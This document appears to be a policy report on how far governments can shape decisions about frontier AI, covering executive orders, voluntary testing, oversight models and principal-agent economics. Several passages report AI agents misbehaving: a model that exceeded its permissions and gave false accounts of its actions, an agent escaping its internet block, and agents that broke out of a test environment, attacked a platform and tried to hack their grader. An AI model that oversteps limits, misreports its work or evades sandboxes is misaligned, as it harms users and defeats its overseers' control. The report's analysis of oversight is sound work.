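# Governments and AI companies: can states keep real control over frontier AI decisions?

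## Who makes decisions about frontier AI, and what it means for a state to have a say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, carry out research, operate other programs and work through long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, most of them American, train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these frontier developers. Training takes chips, data centres and electricity, together called "compute", on a scale that few organisations can pay for. It produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model.

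Governments have a stake in what frontier AI companies do, from its effect on cyber attacks to its effect on the daily work of ministries, but they mostly get involved late. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), argues that states once directed much of the innovation that shaped their countries and now react to choices that private firms have already made. Governments can change some of those choices more than others.

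### The decisions in the life of a model

The developer decides how large a model will be, what data go into it and which abilities the training rewards. No federal agency in the United States licenses training runs. The companies also decide when to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

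Developers next use new models internally, for their own code and research, before anyone outside can buy them. The developer alone decides when a model is fit for this use, which can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named one of the models that played a key role. It later deactivated that model, Fortune (2026) reported.

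Developers also decide whether and when to release a model, but the US government now has a role in the process. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access before release. Law firms differ on the timing of this access. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the government gets access 30 days before public release. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the access period lasts up to 30 days and ends when the company shares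 the model with trusted partners, so public release may come later. Both firms agree that the order rules out a compulsory licence.

Who gets access is the most contested decision of the six. Developers sometimes choose vetted access, releasing a model only to approved users or countries. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In July 2026 CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the Trump administration had begun to choose which companies and bodies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews reposted the article as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the government gives no approvals for private companies' releases. The two accounts may both be true, because the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model,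 and a company can agree to such a request without the government issuing an approval.

The developer also decides first which uses to permit, by writing the terms of use and training the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A government can forbid a use on its own territory or bargain over terms when it is the customer, but it seldom writes the initial rules.

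After an incident, the developer is usually the first to know, and so decides what to switch off and whom to tell. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was meant to have no internet access got around the block and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and it told the public five days later, on 25 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In another case, Australian authorities complained that OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell them that one of its agents had got into a government website, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

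### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. It intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and designed it to finish complex tasks without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

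Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved on what she called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of its own actions. The improvement seems to have partly caused these faults, since a model trained to keep going when a task is hard may also keep going when it reaches something it is forbidden to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported Jain as saying that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though the Journal's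 report did not identify them.

This was a decision about public safety. Millions of people let such agents into their email, files and company systems, and an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did can do damage that nobody notices for some time. OpenAI designed the tests, set the pass mark, read the results and made the decision. None of the press accounts mentions a government requesting or approving the decision, or examining the model first. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, however, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, and OpenAI may have done the same in September without the press reporting it.

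There is good reason to think OpenAI took its own standard seriously when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, because the news came a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a product. But the same discretion had let it release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. OpenAI can still use the withheld model's base for further training, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then it had resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI also decided how long the delay would last and what the remedy would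 be.

### Four forms of oversight

The Astra decision is a case of **self-regulation**, in which the company writes the rules, applies them to itself and may change them. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safety precautions to the risks a model presents. Self-regulation is fast, and the people who apply it know the system better than anyone else. Its weakness showed in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic looked at comparable risks and only one of them paused.

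In a **partnership**, government and company exchange information or access by agreement, and either side can withdraw. On paper, the June order is a partnership, as is the White House Accord, under which six companies have promised outside auditors and board committees. Partnerships can start quickly. Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models. Lawfare, a journal of national security law, asked why companies would welcome an order that cannot compel them, and answered in part that the framework's terms did not exist yet. Just Security, another law and policy journal, objected that the purpose of a safety regime is to bind developers who would rather not take part, which a voluntary regime cannot do.

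In **co-regulation**, industry writes or applies the rules under a public body's legal authority. California comes close to this. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but each company writes its own framework. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

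**Independent public oversight** requires a public body that has its own legal powers, has a right to the information it needs, and can rule against a company without the company's consent. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed parts of this for frontier AI, including evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems. As of late November 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills.

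US practice no longer fits neatly under any one of these headings. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that within weeks of the June order the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two leading models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, and points to the export controls that forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access in June. If that reading is right, companies take part in a partnership knowing that the government can use stronger powers. Such a system can restrain an unwilling developer, which answers the objection in Just Security, but that does not make it independent public oversight. In October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New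 De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed even which models it covers as an open question.

### Sovereignty, agency and sovereign AI

Atlantic Council's *Sovereign remedies* starts from a definition of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory, which is a legal status. Agency here means the ability to change the outcome of a particular AI decision, as distinct from being consulted about it. A state can be fully sovereign and have almost no agency. Economists draw a similar distinction between formal authority, the legal right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information. For example, a parliament may have every right to ban a dangerous model but still rely on the developer to learn that the model is dangerous.

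A state's control also depends on where developers are based. The United States and China are the main host states, meaning that they have legal jurisdiction over a frontier developer's headquarters. A host state can give orders to the people who hold the model weights, and it can forbid exports. Every other state can regulate only what the company does on its territory, such as sales, data centres and the handling of citizens' data. It can ban a model, but then its own hospitals and firms go without, while training continues abroad. Computing hardware is just as unevenly distributed. Song and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, 15 per cent in China and roughly 10 per cent everywhere else. Other countries can get access if they accept conditions. For example, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export controls and limits on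 work with China in return for advanced US compute.

Many governments have responded with plans for "sovereign AI", a term with several definitions. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, defines it as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A coalition on AI governance at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum goes further, saying a country should be able to understand and develop AI systems and also keep control and self-determination over them. Song and colleagues drop the emphasis on production and treat sovereignty as a continuum, on which a state's place depends on whether it can make deliberate choices about AI and has a fallback if outside access fails.

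The United States is as sovereign as a country can be by Nvidia's definition, yet Washington had no visible part in OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Domestic production puts AI developers within reach of a government's laws, but the other two definitions better capture what the government does with that power.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, two Accenture employees writing in a personal capacity, turn the continuum into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and "norms" (N), the fit between AI systems and local languages and values. The sovereignty index is a weighted sum:

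S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights add up to 1 and express the government's priorities. Spending raises each score with diminishing returns, and data and compute together also raise control over models. The government chooses its spending and its openness to the outside world, O, to maximise αS + (1 − α)G(O) − λP(O). Here G is the benefit of foreign technology and research, P the exposure to foreign suppliers, α the weight on sovereignty and λ the sensitivity to risk. Singh and Sengupta set G(O) = g ln(1 + kO) and P(O) = pO, so the best level of openness is (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, as long as that figure lies between 0 and 1. Openness should therefore fall as dependence becomes more harmful, but complete isolation makes sense only where even the first small increase in openness does more harm than good. They call the resulting policy managed interdependence.

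In an index built as a weighted sum, good data and strong support for local languages can make up for having no control over any model. But a government that a foreign developer has just refused can't substitute data or language support for control. Such an index may help a finance ministry divide a budget, but it is a poor guide to whether the state can affect a particular decision.

### Five tests of agency

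The following tests are this report's own working criteria, not an established standard. They apply to one decision at a time, so a state may pass them for decisions about access to a model but fail them for decisions about training.

1. **Knowledge in time.** The state learns of the decision, and of the facts behind it, while it can still act.
2. **Effect.** The state's choice changes the outcome. A hearing that leaves the company's plan as it was does not count.
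3. **Enforcement.** If the company refuses, the state can make it comply.
4. **Fallback.** If a company or a foreign government withholds a model or service, the state can carry on without it.
5. **Accountability.** The state acts under law, and courts, legislators and the public can find out what it did and contest it. Without this test, a leader who rearranged a release by private telephone call would score full marks.

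The public record of the Astra case is too thin to show how much Washington knew. OpenAI had promised early access to covered models and had spoken to the administration about the previous delay. But the NSA's test measures cyber capability, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its permissions and gave misleading reports. A government might have received the model on schedule and still not checked for those problems. Other governments were worse placed to know. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had examined GPT-6 Astra, but the press accounts don't mention it testing the successor.

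On the available evidence, no state passes the test of effect, because none is known to have made a choice. OpenAI and a cautious government would probably have wanted the same thing in September, so their agreement would show little about who would have won a dispute. The harder case would be a developer that wanted to release a model with these faults.

The United States would have had some means of enforcement in that dispute, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models suggest, though no federal statute sets a standard for an agent's honesty or obedience. Another country could have kept the model out of its own market but could not have stopped OpenAI from using it internally in California.

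A government that had hoped for the new version hardly needed a fallback, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the government lost only an upgrade. A foreign health service that relied on the existing model would have needed one if OpenAI or the US government had withdrawn it.

Accountability is the clearest failure. Jain gave newspapers a fairly candid explanation, but she chose what to include. Because the framework was voluntary, no agency could demand the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. If officials did see them in private, the public cannot judge how they interpreted the results.

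## The argument that governments and AI companies should decide together

During 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each asked governments to take a larger part in decisions about frontier AI, with their own companies as partners. Their statements differ in detail but share an argument with four premises:

1. Developers know far more than governments about what their models can do and how they fail.
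2. Governments have the legitimacy to set rules for the public and the coercive power to enforce them.
3. Competition stops any one company from holding back by itself.
4. AI advances faster than legislatures can pass laws.

If all four premises hold, a company that decides alone has no mandate and cannot be very cautious, while a government that decides alone lacks the facts. The fourth premise adds that the two should start deciding together before the law is ready. The argument also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that the companies' interests are close enough to the public's for governments to rely on what the companies tell them.

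### How well the premises hold

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 summit in June that technologists have "special knowledge about AI" but no "special wisdom about humanity", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar point about regulators, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. He gives this as one reason Anthropic at first asked lawmakers only for transparency.

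Developers' knowledge has limits too. OpenAI knew more than any ministry about the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, but that knowledge did not prevent it. About 1,200 of the company's agents got out of their test environment and hundreds of them attacked the platform, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

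On the second premise, Altman told the G7 that his industry develops the technology and "the citizens of the free world make the rules". Voters can remove a government but not OpenAI's board. Governments can also compel companies to act, and some critics think this power matters most. Amodei has compared outside evaluators who work inside a developer to the supervisors regulators place in banks. The political communication scholar David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

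The premise about competition comes in two versions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, prefer the stag hunt in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). In that game, hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves for the hare only if they doubt that the others will stay.

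Some invented payoffs show how a prisoner's dilemma differs from a stag hunt. Two companies each choose to pace or to race. Each gets 4 if both pace and 2 if both race, and a company that paces while its rival races gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma the lone racer gets 5, so racing is better whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt the lone racer gets only 3, because a temporary lead in a dangerous technology is worth less than shared progress at a safer speed. If p is the chance that the rival will pace, a company in the stag hunt should pace when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds. Good evidence about what the rival is doing may therefore be enough to change the outcome of a stag hunt, while the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma changes only if someone changes the payoffs, for example with a fine.

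The game the players are in depends on how much they think the winner gets. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for an agreement that both would rationally keep. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a government that believes this is in a situation closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

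Companies sometimes held back alone in 2026, which contradicts the strict form of the premise. OpenAI did so when it paused in August and again when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also outlines powers for a new law, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, told both companies to go ahead and slow down without anyone's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). But OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model within about seven weeks, and an agent that exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. These cases give little evidence about whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals sold better models.

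The companies could try to solve this by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including bare agreements between competitors to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a joint slowdown as an output restriction, which a safety justification would be unlikely to save. A court would view an agreement to fund safety research together very differently if each company set its own timetable. Amodei concedes the problem and suggests government mediation or an antitrust waiver. This is the strongest argument for a shared decision, because the companies may need the government's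 help even when they all want the same thing.

To illustrate the fourth premise, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress may need to act. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his conclusion that companies should voluntarily set standards together while lawmakers work on regulation.

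The premise that governments are slow is true of legislatures but less true of governments as a whole. In June 2026, the Trump administration both issued its executive order and imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Such executive action is fast partly because legislators have no say in it and courts review it only afterwards, if at all. Voluntary standards have a related drawback, because whatever the companies agree on while Congress deliberates will probably be the starting point for the eventual law.

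The remaining assumption, which is unstated, is about interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, he adds that Amodei is not concerned enough to delay the sale.

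### What the company leaders propose

Altman made his appeal to the G7 leaders on 17 June 2026 in Évian-les-Bains, France. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, according to excerpts released by OpenAI and quoted in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). The session was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* confirmed further remarks. Altman said that no single lab should be making the decisions, and he proposed an international forum to set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and help countries cooperate.

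Two weeks later, in the Financial Times, Sam Altman described the forum as a US-led body that would make the technology available to nations and companies that take part and follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Losing access is a real sanction, but mainly for those who buy frontier AI. OpenAI's domestic proposals are vaguer about restraining developers. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' policy statements. OpenAI would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing US government body, as the main tester of models, but does not address whether the center could halt a release, a power a government would need if it disagreed with OpenAI.

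Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog in July. He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokers under federal supervision and is funded by industry fees. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* reported that developers would share each new model with the body 30 days before launch, and that it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. The reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become a condition of selling in the market. In Google's corporate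 version, developers would certify their own models to the body before release. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google presents this as certification, not as a government power to block.

In late July the argument gained support from the companies' own staff. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was signed by 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei was one of them. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, rather than for a slowdown itself. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down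 alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it was not a revolt against management.

The fullest statement of this argument, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building the next generation. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions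 of dollars of damage. The timescale is his own judgement. The Hugging Face attack shows only that the agents' behaviour was bad enough for an attack like that, not how soon agents will be capable of one.

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan emphasizes voluntary steps, but Amodei thinks regulating all US frontier companies would work best because it would reach those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his passage on regulation to attack it.

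The three executives agree on independent testing before release, a single body to set standards, American leadership, and rules that cover only the most powerful models (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). They disagree about who should make the final decision (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous models from the start. Hassabis would begin with an industry-funded body, and Altman with a forum. All three could describe their plans as deciding together, but only Amodei's would clearly let a government stop a release the developer wanted.

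### Why a veto may not be enough

A government with a veto over a shared decision may still have less influence over it than the company does. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the source of the distinction between formal and real authority. Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works under the principal. The two must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some projects are good and at least one is terrible, but they all look alike to anyone who has not studied them. The principal learns which are which with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability with more effort.

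A principal who has the facts picks the best project from the principal's own point of view. If only the agent has them, the agent recommends a favourite and the principal approves it. The principal has no better information to act on, and expects the recommendation to beat doing nothing because the agent also wants to avoid the terrible projects. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The principal's expected payoff is therefore:

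E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the principal's effort

The best project is worth B to the principal. The agent's favourite project is worth αB to the principal on average, so α measures how closely their interests agree. With probability (1 − E)·e, the agent in effect makes the decision, even though the principal could have said no.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the projects are models that the developer wants to release. If the government cannot assess a model, its veto becomes a formality. Aghion and Tirole also found that the agent gains real authority when decisions are urgent or the principal is overloaded. The speed of AI therefore shifts control towards the companies, even though Amodei gives it as a reason for governments and companies to work together.

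Approving the agent's proposals makes sense only if they are good for the principal on average, and nobody can assume that with frontier AI. A release can make money for a company while harming people who never bought the product.

Suppose developers propose 100 releases. Ninety are worth +1 each to the public, and the other 10 are worth −L each. Approving everything gives the public 90 − 10L and blocking everything gives it 0, so approving everything is better only if L is below 9. Now suppose the state detects and blocks a share d of the harmful releases and approves the rest. The public then gets 90 − 10(1 − d)L, which is above zero as long as L is below 9/(1 − d). That threshold is about 13 if d is 30 per cent and 45 if d is 80 per cent.

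| Cost of each harmful release (L) | Approve everything | Detect 30% | Detect 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +40 | +55 | +80 |
| 10 | −10 | +20 | +70 |
| 20 | −110 | −50 | +50 |
| 50 | −410 | −260 | −10 |

If L is 20, a state that catches 30 per cent of harmful releases would do better to block everything, while one that catches 80 per cent can safely let the rest through. Better testing therefore benefits developers too, because it gives a cautious government a reason to approve their models.

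The example favours the state by assuming that officials never block a good model by mistake. If they wrongly block 10 per cent of the good ones, the threshold at 80 per cent detection drops from 45 to 40.5. A rare disaster makes a much bigger difference. Suppose nine of the harmful releases each do 1 unit of harm and the tenth does 500. The average harm is then 50.9, so even the state with 80 per cent detection would do better to block everything, unless it is especially good at spotting the worst case. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether such a release is likely, and neither governments nor companies have the data to settle it.

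Better oversight also has a drawback. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent gets the full benefit of its effort only when the principal is uninformed, because an informed principal makes the decision anyway. The agent's gain from extra effort is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that the principal is informed. If the principal is informed 30 per cent of the time, the agent keeps 70 per cent of its original incentive to find things out. If the principal is informed 80 per cent of the time, the agent keeps 20 per cent. Aghion and Tirole were describing an employee's search for good projects, but the same reasoning extends to safety. A company that expects the government to overrule it has less reason to look hard for faults, and even less reason to report them.

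The prospect of a veto can discourage companies from reporting harmful releases, which undoes some of the gain from oversight. Say the state finds 30 per cent of harmful releases with its own tests, and companies voluntarily report another 50 per cent. If the prospect of a veto halves the voluntary reports, total detection falls from 80 to 55 per cent and the threshold falls from 45 to 20. A legal duty to report could restore the lost incentive, but only if someone outside the company can tell when it has not looked for harm.

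### Three objections

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks government control would do more damage than the risks it is meant to prevent. His paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try competing ideas and constant turnover shows which ones work. He argues that under government control, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, and progress would stagnate. He mainly criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies and reported talks in the Trump administration about taking shares or a portion of the profits.

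Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations", so his argument does not rule out a safety test that every sufficiently powerful model must pass. It is stronger against case-by-case bargaining. If officials choose which companies may use a new model, as CNBC reported in July, they are picking winners in much the way he fears.

Meta takes the concern about innovation further and rejects review before release altogether. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, it would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, but says that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. The worked example gives a rough way to judge this. Suppose L is 10, and review detects 30 per cent of the harmful releases but delays every good one by a month. Review then prevents 30 units of harm. The delay would cancel that gain only if it destroyed a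 third of the value of each good release, because a third of 90 is 30. That seems a lot for one month, so Meta would need to show that the lead over China is that fragile.

Aidan Gomez is chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments. In an essay Cohere published the day after Amodei's, he says he wants guardrails but does not want a few dominant Silicon Valley firms to write them, and he calls the proposed coordination a cartel. His best example is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings, so it gave official status to three firms and never published criteria by which others could earn it. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, and they went on to give their top grade to the mortgage securities behind the financial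 crisis. Gomez also cites Europe's carmakers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that vehicles were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

Gomez runs a competitor of the companies he criticises, but lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms have also asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Amodei can answer that he would prefer regulation of every frontier company to a private agreement, and that smaller firms would be exempt from rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power.

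The ratings example also supports a stronger public role. The commission relied on private judgements without setting open criteria for who could make them, and the rating firms were paid by their customers. A public body that published its criteria and controlled the evaluators' pay would avoid both mistakes. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues for this middle position, in which governments accept the executives' offer, bring officials and civil society into the writing of standards, and make the results enforceable. Gomez's objection is still a strong one against a waiver that merely permits the largest companies to agree on limits.

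Landemore and Tang object to the government's role in the partnership as well as the companies'. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. But the US and Chinese governments are also in a race, and neither will trust the other as a judge. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people who deliberate on a question and report their conclusions. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both laboratories and national governments.

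Altman's remarks to the G7 illustrate a gap in legitimacy. He said that the citizens of the free world make the rules, and also that OpenAI is an American company and "will be governed by the laws of the United States". German and Japanese citizens cannot vote for the people who make those laws, so a decision shared by the US government and OpenAI may have a democratic mandate in the United States but not in Germany or Japan.

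A world assembly would have to build its legitimacy from scratch, whereas elected governments already answer to constitutions, courts and voters. It also could not compel a company to comply. Landemore and Tang reply that players in a stag hunt need assurance more than coercion. But assurance requires someone to check who is keeping the agreement, and according to The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The assembly would need observers inside the data centres, and only the companies, or the governments with jurisdiction over them, could let those observers in.

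## What governments can find out: testing, disclosure and technical staff

A government gets most of its information about an unreleased model from the company that trained it. Officials can test the model if the company hands it over, read what the law requires the company to disclose, and ask questions after an accident. In the earlier example of a state with a veto, the outcome depended on the share of harmful releases the state could detect.

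The share of harmful releases that a government catches is roughly the product of three other shares: the risky models it gets to test, the ones among those that it has the staff to test properly, and the dangers that a proper test reveals. If these are 90, 50 and 70 per cent, the government catches about 32 per cent of harmful releases. To catch 80 per cent, it would need about 93 per cent on all three. Multiplying the shares assumes that they are unrelated. If companies keep the models that worry them most out of testing, the true figure is lower.

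### How a government tests an unreleased model

The main US testing body, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

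In May 2026 CAISI, as it was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also works with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The new agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The developer then gives testers access, in the simplest case through an interface where they send the model tasks and receive its answers, as a customer would. But the version customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so testers can't tell whether the model is unable to help with a cyber attack or has only been trained to decline. Developers therefore often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none.

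The fullest access is a copy of the model's weights. With one, testers could run the model on their own computers, examine its internal workings and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A thief could do the same, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Companies that take part in the June executive order's scheme are supposed to get protection for their weights and trade secrets, but the order left the details to officials, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. The framework those officials then wrote is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it lets any agency hold the weights of an unreleased model.

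Some tests also require state secrets. When it set up what is now AISI, the UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can evaluate national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work without knowing what does work. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from several agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

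Testers give the model questions and tasks, try to get around its safeguards with prompts, and let it act as an agent in a practice network. When the AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it found continued improvement in "capture-the-flag" exercises and significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The improvement in simulated attacks is more worrying because a real intrusion usually takes a sequence of steps.

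The June order provides for up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Testers therefore rely on tests they have prepared in advance and have little time to design new ones for unexpected abilities.

Developers can use the findings to fix the model before release. In March 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. By the standard of the five tests, this is a real effect on the product, but a smaller one than delaying or cancelling a release, and AISI can only make recommendations.

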